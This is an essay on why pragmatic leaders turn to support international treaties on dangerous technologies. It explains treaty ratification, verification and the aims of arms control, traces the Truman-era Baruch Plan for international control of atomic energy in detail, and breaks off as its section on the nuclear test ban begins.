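# How pragmatic leaders come to back international treaties on dangerous technologies, from the atomic bomb to AI

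## What it means for a pragmatic leader to change course on a treaty

In arms control, states that remain rivals agree to limit weapons or military technology. The practice is older than the atomic bomb (the naval powers limited their battleships by treaty in 1922), but since 1945 the best-known agreements have concerned nuclear weapons, and the United States and China are now discussing artificial intelligence. Some of the leaders who made such agreements had always wanted disarmament. Others had distrusted arms control, or had put national advantage first, and later came to support a particular treaty. Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan are the most familiar American examples of the second kind. Explaining why such leaders change course, and whether their reasons could apply to AI, requires judging their motives, so some terms need defining before the history.

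A pragmatic leader judges a treaty by what it does for national security or for the leader's own political standing, and has no prior commitment to disarmament. The term overlaps with "realist". In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the first attempts to govern nuclear energy, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) define realists as people who understand international relations in terms of power and national interest and who prefer policies that strengthen their own state against others. Pragmatism is narrower because it describes only how a leader decides about a treaty, but it also covers a leader who mostly wants to win the next election. A hawk, meaning someone known for distrusting concessions to rivals, is not pragmatic if they would refuse any treaty on principle, and neither is a dove who would sign any treaty.

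A pragmatic leader, who judges each treaty by whether it helps the country, can oppose a treaty one year and support it the next after revising only an estimate of the facts. A new policy is therefore weak evidence that the leader's underlying beliefs have changed. In *Changing Course*, Hermann (1990) distinguishes four levels of policy change. In an adjustment, a government does more or less of what it was already doing. In a program change, it keeps its goal but uses different means, such as negotiation instead of force. In a goal change, it replaces the goal, and in a change of international orientation, it shifts many policies at once. Hermann treats everything above an adjustment as major. A pragmatic leader's turn towards arms control will usually be a program change, because the leader still wants security against the rival but now thinks a treaty is a cheaper or safer way to get it.

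Hermann considers only governments that correct their own policy, not those where new people arrive with new ideas. That distinction is hard to apply to treaties, which often take longer to negotiate than a president stays in office, so the test here is the leader's own record. A leader changes course by proposing or accepting a limit that he or she had previously opposed or neglected, whether before or after taking office.

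### Proposing, signing, ratifying and keeping

Proposing, signing, ratifying and keeping a treaty are four different acts that are easily confused. Proposing one demands the least of a leader, who can put forward a plan expecting the rival to refuse it and still get credit for trying. Signing means that negotiators have settled a text and that each government intends to go further with it. Ratification is the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that some agreements a US President signs may never enter into force. Keeping a treaty takes years and falls largely to successors, who may not share the signer's reasons.

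*International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, points out that the President ratifies U.S. treaties, although people often say the Senate does. The Senate must first consent by a two-thirds majority, which gives sceptics leverage. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must approve, so 34 can block the treaty. A president whose party holds 55 seats and votes together still needs 12 votes from the other side, and some of those will probably have to come from senators who doubt the whole idea of the treaty.

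Senators who doubt a treaty can also ask for conditions instead of trying to defeat it. The Senate may attach reservations that limit what the country takes on, understandings that set out how the country reads a clause, or requirements that the President report or certify something (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). The President cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions. If the Senate amends the text itself, the other parties must agree to the change. A president who needs the sceptics' votes will start bargaining with them well before signing.

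Commentators estimate that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country without being submitted to the Senate for consent. Arms limits are harder to set this way. According to Mulligan, a 1961 law generally bars the government from obliging the country to limit its forces in a militarily significant manner except through a treaty or further legislation. Mulligan also reports that the Senate, when consenting to several arms control treaties, has declared that it will consider such limits only as treaties.

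A leader in Moscow or Beijing doesn't need a two-thirds vote to ratify a treaty. But Hermann stresses that every regime depends on some constituency, such as a party faction or the officer corps, and those people can resist a treaty too. Their resistance is much harder to see than a legislative vote.

### Treaties, political commitments and verification

In international law, a treaty is any agreement between states that they intend to be legally binding. In US law, the word covers only agreements that have the Senate's consent. A political commitment is a public or private undertaking between governments that is not legally binding. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, for example, 35 states made political commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building.

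Telling a binding text from a non-binding one takes attention to wording. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, the United States explained that it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts and avoids calling non-binding ones agreements. Historians and journalists, like most people in ordinary speech, use "agreement" for both. Titles are a poor guide, and the State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs cautions that a document called a "Memorandum of Understanding" may still be binding.

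A political commitment appeals to a pragmatic leader because Congress need not approve it. The executive branch must send significant commitments to Congress afterward, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this rule exempts those made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies and may not cover oral understandings. But a successor can drop a political commitment without breaking international law, and making one takes the leader little political effort. Other things equal, it is therefore weaker evidence of a change of course than a treaty that the leader had to get through a hostile Senate. It may still matter a good deal, because breaking a public promise has consequences.

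Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Rivals need it because a state that disarms while its opponent cheats can end up worse off than with no agreement. A state can do some of this checking from outside with its own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Some checking requires on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors enter a state's territory or facilities, and governments have often found that hard to accept. A total ban can be easier to police than a partial one, because any test or deployment is then a violation.

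A sceptical leader may demand inspections to verify a treaty out of real worry about cheating, or because the other side is sure to refuse them. If the leader later relaxes the demand, or keeps insisting after the rival has conceded most of it, that also gives observers evidence of the motive.

### What a state may want from arms control

Arms control has more than one purpose. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and traces each to a different theory of why wars start.

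People who seek disarmament tend to blame the interests and habits of mind that grow up around armies and arms makers. They want to reduce weapons overall and eventually dismantle the institutions that promote them. Because they expect this to take a long time, they often support a modest treaty as a first step. Critics reply that disarmament may remove the forces that deter an attack, and that arsenals may be more a symptom of political conflict than its source.

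The argument from stability is that some weapons give an advantage to whoever strikes first, which makes a crisis more dangerous whatever anyone intends. Between nuclear powers, good missile defences and fast, accurate missiles both count as destabilising. Newcomers find this perverse, but either could threaten a rival's ability to retaliate and so tempt the rival to fire early. Advocates of stability want to limit such weapons permanently, but not those that can survive a first strike, such as missile submarines. The main objection is that weapons do not divide so neatly into safe and dangerous kinds.

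Leaders who seek advantage from a treaty see particular states as the problem. They find a treaty useful if it holds back the dangerous state more than their own, and they may discard it when circumstances change. Maurer gives several reasons a rival might still sign, and the most interesting is that each side can gain in a different place. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, while an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific left Japan the stronger power in its own region.

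A pragmatic leader can back a treaty for any of these purposes, including disarmament, as long as the leader's reasons are security or politics. A treaty can also serve more than one purpose, and Maurer argues that the successful agreements of the past did. Leaders must bargain with other countries and with factions at home at the same time, and the domestic bargain is easier when factions can support the same text for incompatible reasons. This is a sensible account of how treaties pass, but it also means that a signature alone does not show which purpose the leader had in mind.

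### Five explanations and how to test them

Fear is the simplest candidate explanation for a leader's change of course. A test, an accident or a crisis shows the leader what a technology can do, and the leader concludes that unlimited competition is too dangerous. Dates are the most important evidence for testing this explanation. If private letters and minutes show the leader asking for limits before the event, the event did not create the wish for them, though it may have given the leader an opportunity to act. Speeches are weak evidence, because a leader who wanted the treaty for other reasons would also cite the danger. Haesebrouck and Joly (2020) stress in *Foreign Policy Change*, a review of the research, that events alter policy only when decision-makers notice them and revise their beliefs. It therefore helps to check whether an equally serious earlier scare failed to change the same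 leader's mind.

A leader may instead have judged that the treaty would give the country an advantage, either by freezing its lead or, if it is behind, by stopping a race it cannot afford. We would then expect the leader to have seen estimates of the military balance before deciding, and to have bargained hard over the terms that preserved the advantage. This explanation fits badly if the leader gave up something the armed forces valued and got nothing comparable in return. Only assessments from the time should count as evidence, because almost any treaty looks advantageous to its signers in hindsight.

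Scientists, officials and envoys may also bring a leader a new idea. Hermann describes groups within a government that push for a new direction, and suggests that mid-level officials are sometimes better placed than their superiors to see that a policy is failing. This kind of persuasion can be traced when a memorandum sets out an argument or terms that the leader later repeats. The case for the advisers' influence is weaker if the leader appointed them because they already shared the leader's view, and weaker still if the leader reached the agreement over their objections.

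Domestic politics can lead a leader to change course on a treaty without thinking any differently about the weapon. The legislature may refuse to fund the weapon, or the leader may want a success to show voters. If politics is the reason, we would expect the leader to discuss elections, polls and vote counts in private, and the policy to follow them. Keeping a negotiation secret through an election, or persisting despite the party's objections, is evidence of another motive. Politics may also determine the timing of a proposal that a leader makes for other reasons.

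Learning is slower than any of these. The leader comes to see the problem itself differently, and might go from trying to win a race to trying to avoid a war that neither side wants. Hermann names failure as one of the most basic triggers and warns that change does not always imply learning. If a leader has learned, their private reasoning should shift over months or years, and the new view should outlast the pressure that prompted it. A leader who drops the new view once the crisis or the election is over probably hasn't learned.

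More than one of these can be true of the same decision. A shock may prompt a leader to seek advice, and an adviser may already have a plan. Hermann breaks decisions into stages, including recognising that a policy is failing, connecting the failure to the policy, working out alternatives and building agreement on one. Placing each document at its stage helps to separate the causes. A memorandum that arrives when the leader is already comparing alternatives may have shaped the proposal without causing anyone to want one.

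The evidence about leaders' motives is uneven. Officials write memoranda to persuade colleagues and sometimes to protect themselves. Maurer remarks on how thin the Soviet material is compared with the American, as do Zaidi and Dafoe. Hardly any private papers are available for leaders still in office, so judgements about the motives behind current AI diplomacy have to rest on public statements and timing, and deserve less confidence.

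### The choice of cases

The cases include several treaties, on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and missiles. They also include the failed American plan of 1946 to put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority, and the diplomacy on AI between Washington and Beijing, which is still under way. The failed plan is useful because, if all the cases were successes, every feature they share would look like a cause. If fear and expert advice were as strong in 1946 as they were before the later treaties, they cannot be enough to produce a treaty.

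Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the 1946 episode is in some respects a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They look for lessons more in how decision-makers formed their beliefs along the way than in the result. Studying a handful of cases does not remove that worry. Haesebrouck and Joly recommend comparing instances of change with similar instances of continuity. Earlier refusals by the same leaders provide some of that contrast, but most of the leaders studied here eventually changed course. The cases can therefore suggest why pragmatic leaders change course, but not how often they do. Most of the cases also concern nuclear weapons, which differ from AI in ways that limit how much carries over.

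## Truman and the plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up in stages if all countries placed their dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. This proposal for international control, as people then called it, became known as the Baruch Plan. Talks on the plan had failed by the end of the year, but some people who want safeguards on AI still study it for lessons. President Harry Truman approved the offer, but the idea came to him from scientists and officials who had been arguing about it since 1944, several of whom changed their minds more than he did.

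### Bohr, Bush and Conant

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the idea to the two leaders who controlled the bomb project, meeting British Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb and to open talks on controlling it. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr warned of a postwar arms race. He wanted scientists of all countries to exchange information fully, and governments to give one another some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to the American plants.

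Neither leader acted on this. Churchill complained that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt, who avoided disagreeing with people to their faces, let Bohr leave believing he had made an impression. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Roosevelt mostly came away from the meeting wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had better access. On 30 September 1944 they gave Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, a memorandum. They put the American and British lead at three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the wartime bomb programme. They doubted that the United States could corner the world's uranium. A country with a short lead and no way to extend it gains from an agreement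 that stops others from catching up in secret. Bush and Conant therefore proposed sharing the science, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and giving an international organisation the right to inspect. Their case was easier for a Secretary of War to accept than Bohr's, because it held even for someone who cared only about American security.

### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson at first wanted major concessions from the Soviet Union in return for any atomic information. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to insist on a "real quid pro quo", such as more liberal government there. By June 1945, after Roosevelt's death, Stimson would also accept a settlement over Eastern Europe or international control itself. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that he and Truman agreed that month that Truman would stall if anyone asked about atomic weapons at the coming Allied conference in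 Germany. In July, around the time of the first bomb test, Stimson went back to demanding liberalisation first.

In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, Stimson recalled telling Truman at Potsdam that it might be unsafe to share the bomb with a police state. He still hoped for more liberty in the Soviet Union, but he had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb to bring it about. He now proposed a covenant in which the Soviets would refrain from building a bomb, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use their own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe find the idea poorly thought out because Stimson included no safeguards and no penalty for breaking the promise.

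They also suggest that retirement may have made Stimson's change of view easier, since a man about to leave office can propose a bold policy at little risk. That may explain when he spoke up, but it explains less about what he proposed, because he had already set out the problem of governing atomic weapons after the war in a memorandum that April. His advice on the question had been shifting for nine months, which looks more like learning than a farewell gesture. We can't check whether his new view would have lasted, because he left the government the same month he made the proposal.

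### From the cabinet to Moscow

Stimson presented his memorandum to the cabinet just before he retired. It caused some confusion, as several of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Truman asked his officials for their views in writing, and an archive has published summaries of some of the papers in his files. *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) summarizes a memorandum that urged an early approach to the Soviet Union, a gradual exchange of information, and a mutual promise to stop developing weapons, with enough inspection to create confidence. Pages 58-59 of the same files contain a letter from Philip Fleming, the head of the Federal Works Agency. He considered secrecy futile because scientists everywhere already had the basic knowledge, and he wanted to trade the bomb secret for Soviet science.

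The Secretary of the Interior proposed in a memorandum (pages 61-63) that governments share scientific information freely and renounce the use of atomic weapons. In a letter (pages 65-66), he regretted that the United States had not approached friendly nations immediately after using the bomb, and he suggested that scientists from the three big powers hold a conference to explore technical controls and mutual inspection. The Attorney General, in his own letter (pages 56-57), opposed sharing information with Russia and wanted Congress to take up the question.

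The public was also inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans told pollsters they did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Scientists kept explaining that there was no single secret. The basic physics was public, and other countries mainly lacked industry, money and experience.

Truman committed himself to international control in October 1945. In a message to Congress on the 3rd, he asked for a domestic commission to control atomic energy and announced talks with Britain and Canada about controlling it internationally. In a speech on the 27th, he set out the principles behind the policy: no country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long, no adequate defence against them was in sight, and the first steps in making bomb material were the same as those for peaceful uses. In *The Baruch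 Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) traces most of these principles to a committee that Stimson had led in May, whose members included Bush and Conant. Truman's advisers had therefore supplied his reasoning, but Zaidi and Dafoe believe that domestic pressure determined the timing, since he endorsed international control in principle before his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

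On 15 November Truman, the British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian Prime Minister Mackenzie King promised to share basic science with all nations. They would withhold industrial knowledge, which was nearly the same as the knowledge needed for weapons, until safeguards existed, and they asked the United Nations to set up a commission to design them. When Britain later wanted help to build an atomic plant, Truman called the idea "exceedingly unwise" and pointed to the joint promise to seek international control, according to the letter in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper report from 1956. He may simply have been consistent, but he may also have been glad of a principled reason to keep the knowledge at home.

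Byrnes also changed his position that autumn. He had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and took up a cooperative plan from Bush only when he saw that the bomb had not done so. The plan would start with free exchange among scientists, move on to inspection and the gradual sharing of technical knowledge, and end with the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. State Department officials then changed it so that one stage could begin before the previous one had finished.

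Byrnes presented the proposal in Moscow in December without its key passages on proceeding in stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them. Byrnes had also left powerful sceptics in Congress out of the planning, and they worked against him. The Soviet government agreed to a UN commission on condition that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote.

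### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have worked

The United States now had a seat on a commission but no detailed plan to put before it. Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to lead a committee on safeguards, partly to keep Congress from taking atomic diplomacy away from the State Department. Bush and Conant joined it, as did John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. The committee then appointed a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Three of the others came from industry, and the fifth member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

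Groves had tried to install his own advisers instead. The choice of board mattered because most of its members knew little about atomic energy and learned the subject from Oppenheimer. He then took the lead in drafting the report and included many of the ideas that atomic scientists had been promoting in public. The board finished in under eight weeks. Oppenheimer had more influence over the content of a proposal than any other adviser in the episode, but he had almost none over Truman, who had met him in October and afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist".

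The consultants first had to decide whether inspection would be enough. If governments kept their own uranium plants and promised never to make weapons, the plants would look much the same whether or not the governments kept that promise. An inspector would have to spot a small diversion of material or guess at a government's intentions. An agency that only inspected would also lose touch with the technology, and *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, explains that the consultants feared it would not know enough to recognise a threat (Summerscales, 2026). They saw "no prospect for security" in a ban on weapons backed only by inspection (quoted in HistoryCentral, *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*). Acheson's committee agreed, writing in the letter that accompanied the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope (Acheson,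 1946).

The consultants proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from governments. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and every plant that could produce bomb material. It would also do research, including on explosives, so that its staff stayed ahead of anyone who might cheat. Governments and companies could still run research laboratories and power stations, but the authority would license them, inspect them and supply their fuel.

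This would make cheating easier to recognise. No government would have a lawful reason to operate a uranium mine or a separation plant, so an inspector who found a government running one could treat it as a warning without having to establish what it was for.

A government could still seize the authority's plants on its own soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a seizure a "clear signal of warlike intent". The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a rough strategic balance, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those within its reach. The others would then have time to take over the plants on their own territory and prepare for atomic war. The scheme therefore protected countries against surprise, but its designers did not claim that it could stop a determined government from making bombs.

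Parts of the plan rested on weak science. Oppenheimer relied on denaturing to separate safe work from dangerous work. This meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. The consultants conceded that a capable country could reverse the process with a large effort. Groves and other scientists attacked the idea soon after the report came out, and it has not worked since. The proposal to control the mines also assumed that good uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for that assumption to hold.

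Under the scheme the United States would eventually lose its atomic monopoly, but the early stages risked so little that a hard-headed reader could support it. The consultants expected the monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway. Meanwhile the United States would release information in steps. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival at most one year of a five-year programme, and doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could manage such a programme at all. The United States could go on making bombs after the talks opened and even after the authority began work. If the plan broke down during the transition, most of the plants would still be in America. Groves, who had told Congress in January that the choice lay between an enforceable world agreement and American supremacy, signed the letter recommending the report.

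The consultants left the most contentious matters to negotiators, including when the United States would stop making bombs and whether the United Nations would destroy the existing ones or keep them. They argued that the order and timing of the steps would affect only whether other nations accepted the plan, not whether it could work. That distinction is reasonable from an engineer's point of view, but timing was the main issue for the Soviet government, which would have to open its territory while the Americans still had bombs.

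### Why Truman chose Baruch, and what Baruch changed

In March 1946, as the committee finished its report, Truman chose Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch was a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, but he knew little about atomic energy. Truman picked him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Byrnes's atomic policy had met resistance in December because powerful senators felt ignored, and any treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. To get a representative the Senate trusted, Truman gave Baruch power over the policy itself, which undercut the State Department and the people who had written the plan. He soon regretted the appointment, and later said that Baruch had wanted "public recognition".

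Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. But the State Department had published the report in late March, and a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, says this limited his options. After some months of argument, he adopted most of the plan. According to OSTI, his one major change was to add punishment for violators. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted that penalties be "immediate and certain" and that no Security Council member be able to veto them.

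Zaidi and Dafoe identify more changes. Baruch returned mining and refining to private industry, subject to inspection or licensing, and narrowed what the authority would own. He also made a survey of raw materials the first step, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw. But the survey was not far from what the report proposed, since the consultants had already made control of raw materials the authority's first job.

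Baruch's team wanted penalties in writing because it doubted that people would act on a warning alone. On 5 April Oppenheimer went to Baruch's home to explain the report. Hancock, one of Baruch's aides, wrote in his record of the meeting that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war and had failed to prepare. He doubted that Americans would launch an atomic attack because a foreign country had broken the rules, and called this "the crux of the issue". Baruch took up the same theme in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), telling the commission that terror had never stopped men from using a weapon.

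Critics including Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, answered that the veto was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval, and a vote would not make them fight if they were unwilling. This objection seems right, so Baruch's change seems to have put Soviet agreement at risk for little benefit. The Soviet Union was usually outnumbered in the United Nations and regarded the veto as its protection there. Baruch had also praised the clause so strongly to the American public that he could not easily trade it away.

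Truman supported the clause. According to *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, an encyclopedia essay, he thought the Second World War would not have happened if Stimson, as Secretary of State, had been able to threaten force when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. He concluded that the veto made the Security Council useless against a Soviet violation. The State Department's list of official papers, *United States policy at the United Nations*, includes a memorandum from Baruch to Truman and one from Truman to Baruch dated a week before the speech. So Truman had considered the policy before Baruch announced it.

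### What Truman wanted, and how firmly

In one account, Truman was a practical politician who came to support a bold treaty because of the bomb and his advisers. In another, his support was always weak, or was a tactic. His own words partly support each account.

Before the United States used the bomb, Truman (1945), in *Personal diary, July 25, 1945*, called it "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world" and wondered whether it was the fire of biblical prophecy. In American Heritage, Professor Ferrell argued from the diary that the bomb's destructive power had worried Truman more than many historians believed. Yet when Truman wrote the entry, at Potsdam, he was avoiding telling the Soviets clearly about the atomic programme. He sought an agreement only in October, not out of fear but after Stimson, the cabinet and the public had all pressed him.

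For some months afterwards, Truman acted as if an agreement was possible. In February 1946 he wrote to Senator Brien McMahon, who was steering the domestic atomic energy bill, that the new American commission should be able to carry out "at once" any international agreement on inspection or on the production of bomb material (Truman 1946). He released the letter, so it may have been partly for show. But he was asking for legal powers that would be useful only if the talks succeeded, and he had little reason to do that if he wanted only a propaganda victory.

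Truman was much less willing to give anything up. After newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, he declined to back civilian control of atomic energy at home, because public opinion had swung towards the military. In May, Time reported that American officials saw the bomb as one restraint on Soviet power politics, and that Washington meant to "wait & see". By the middle of the year, Truman was refusing to "throw away our gun" until he could be sure nobody else was arming. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, thinks Truman never really supported surrendering the stockpile and agreeing with the Soviets to build no more weapons.

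Two beliefs about the military balance made delay attractive. Groves, who controlled most of the secret information, had persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last a long time. His usual estimate was twenty years. Bush and Conant had estimated three or four, and Stimson's committee, after hearing from industrialists, had estimated three to ten. The Soviets needed four years from Hiroshima. The bomb also seemed to make up for demobilization. Wu reports that the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and American planners relied more on the bomb as the troops left. Few of them knew how small the stockpile was. The country had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, although a war plan from that January had assumed 196. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

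When Baruch resigned in January 1947, Truman wrote to him that the vote on the plan at the end of 1946, ten to nothing with two abstentions, was "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". One of the abstainers was the Soviet Union, the only country whose consent the plan really needed. The letter was a courtesy to a departing envoy and is only weak evidence of what Truman valued, but in it he counted presenting the case well as a success, even without Soviet consent.

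Zaidi and Dafoe tentatively place Truman among the "cautious or cynical cooperators", realists who saw the bomb as a more powerful weapon in a familiar contest between states but still backed international control. Some backed it because it was popular and they expected the Soviet Union to be blamed if the talks failed. Some, like Byrnes, wanted to protect their offices. Others believed that Baruch's terms were the most the United States could safely offer, and were content to keep the American monopoly if the Soviets refused. Realists were a minority of the supporters of international control, but their senior posts gave their support disproportionate weight. They also dropped that support quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that Baruch gave up once negotiations stalled, and the historian Shane Maddock, whom they cite, suggests that Baruch may have designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from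 the start.

"Cautious" describes Truman himself better than "cynical", at least until the spring of 1946. He preferred international control to an arms race, provided that it came with guarantees and that the United States could keep its bombs until those guarantees were working. The historian S. David Broscious, another of Zaidi and Dafoe's sources, summed up this attitude in an essay title, "Longing for International Control, Banking on American Superiority". Then Soviet pressure on Iran and Turkey convinced Truman that concessions would not work, and his interest in international control faded. In Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, his administration was negotiating for its propaganda value by mid-1946.

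Truman is a weak example of a leader who changed course towards a treaty. He had no earlier record of opposing one, and he only made a proposal, so he never had to defend a text in the Senate or abide by its terms. Stimson and Byrnes changed their positions more than he did. Both had wanted to use the bomb as a bargaining chip, but turned to cooperation after deciding that the bargaining would fail.

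### Stalin's reasons, Gromyko's answer and the vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any, so it alone would have had to disarm. Countries would punish violations under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

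| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The international authority owns and runs them, including mines and refineries | The authority owns or manages the most dangerous; private firms mine and refine | Each country keeps its own |
| Checks | The authority's presence in the industry, plus inspection of civilian plants | Inspection and licensing, beginning with a survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council, with no provision for inspections |
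| Punishment | Not specified | Immediate and certain, with no veto | Left to each country's laws; the veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage for negotiators to fix | Given up after the controls are in place | Destroyed within three months |

The two sides could not agree on whether controls or disarmament should come first. The Americans wanted controls first, because otherwise they would give up their bombs without knowing what the Soviets were building. The Soviets wanted the Americans to disarm first, because otherwise foreigners would map Soviet mines and laboratories while the Americans could still bomb them. Historians think that the Soviets did not expect their own plan to succeed either, and proposed it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

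Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy more or less alone. After Hiroshima he committed the country fully to building a bomb. He did not appear to fear the weapon or an arms race very much, and thought he could catch up or compensate with his larger conventional forces. He firmly opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and treated scientific exchange as a way to get American knowledge. Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, since he understood that Truman would not give up his. That is a late recollection from a man who had defended the policy, but it agrees with what Stalin did.

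The negotiations continued through the autumn and grew bitter. The Soviet Foreign Minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October, but then attacked the plan, and Baruch personally, before the General Assembly. The UN commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune dispatch (Kihss, 1946) that Columbia University reprints in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*. The report kept the ban on the veto, and observers expected Gromyko to oppose it in the Security Council, where he could block it.

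In March 1947 the Security Council sent the question of international control back to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. By the middle of that year, Oppenheimer himself had asked Baruch's successor to withdraw the United States from the talks. The commission's members admitted in May 1948 that they had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the discussions stopped that November.

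### Could a different plan have succeeded?

Oppenheimer thought the United States had made serious mistakes. He called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and he criticised Washington for working through UN committees when it could have approached the Soviet leaders directly. In 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but that Americans should still ask why they had failed at something so important to them. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before Baruch revised it, which suggests that a version without his penalties might at least have kept the talks going longer.

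Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better staff work or a more tactful envoy would have changed the result. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and that the others would have been enough without any one of them.

The hardest obstacle to remove was a conflict between openness and security. To rule out a secret bomb programme, the United States needed wide access to Soviet territory. But that access would also have shown American planners what to bomb, and Stalin's government saw it as a threat to its existence. Governments could later watch some nuclear activity from outside by national technical means, but they could not in 1946. Carrying out the plan in stages made the conflict worse, since whichever side opened up or disarmed first would be exposed until the other followed. Wallace complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium resources and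 their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game. His complaint also applies to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, though less strongly, because the consultants had left most of the schedule open.

Both governments also had little political will to reach an agreement. American leaders valued their monopoly and thought they would win an arms race if one came. Stalin wanted a bomb, and the two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine international control succeeding only in very different circumstances. It might have succeeded, for example, if the two powers had been roughly equal in arms or had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, if Stalin had died in 1945 and more accommodating successors had taken over, or if leaders on both sides had feared an arms race far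 more.

Their verdict is convincing for the plans that governments put forward in 1946, but less so for the approach Bohr wanted in 1944. Nobody tried Bohr's approach, and most of what historians know about Stalin's resolve concerns the period after Hiroshima. A frank offer from Roosevelt might have achieved nothing, since Stalin's scientists had started work on a bomb during the war and his spies were already reporting on the American one. But the offer would have come before the United States had used the weapon, and before either government had an arsenal or a public position to defend. The Secretary of the Interior made a more limited version of this point to Truman when he regretted the missed chance of August 1945 and warned that the situation could lead to mutual suspicion and an arms race.

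## Eisenhower, Kennedy and the ban on nuclear tests, 1954–1963

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The negotiations had taken more than eight years, under two American presidents. Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, was unwilling for years to accept a ban on tests alone, but in 1958 he announced a halt to testing. John Kennedy had supported a ban since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, so he had to change his views less than Eisenhower did.

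### The disarmament panel of 1952

In April 1952, six years after the Baruch Plan, Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament. Its members elected Oppenheimer chair. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Vannevar Bush and the CIA's Allen Dulles among the consultants.

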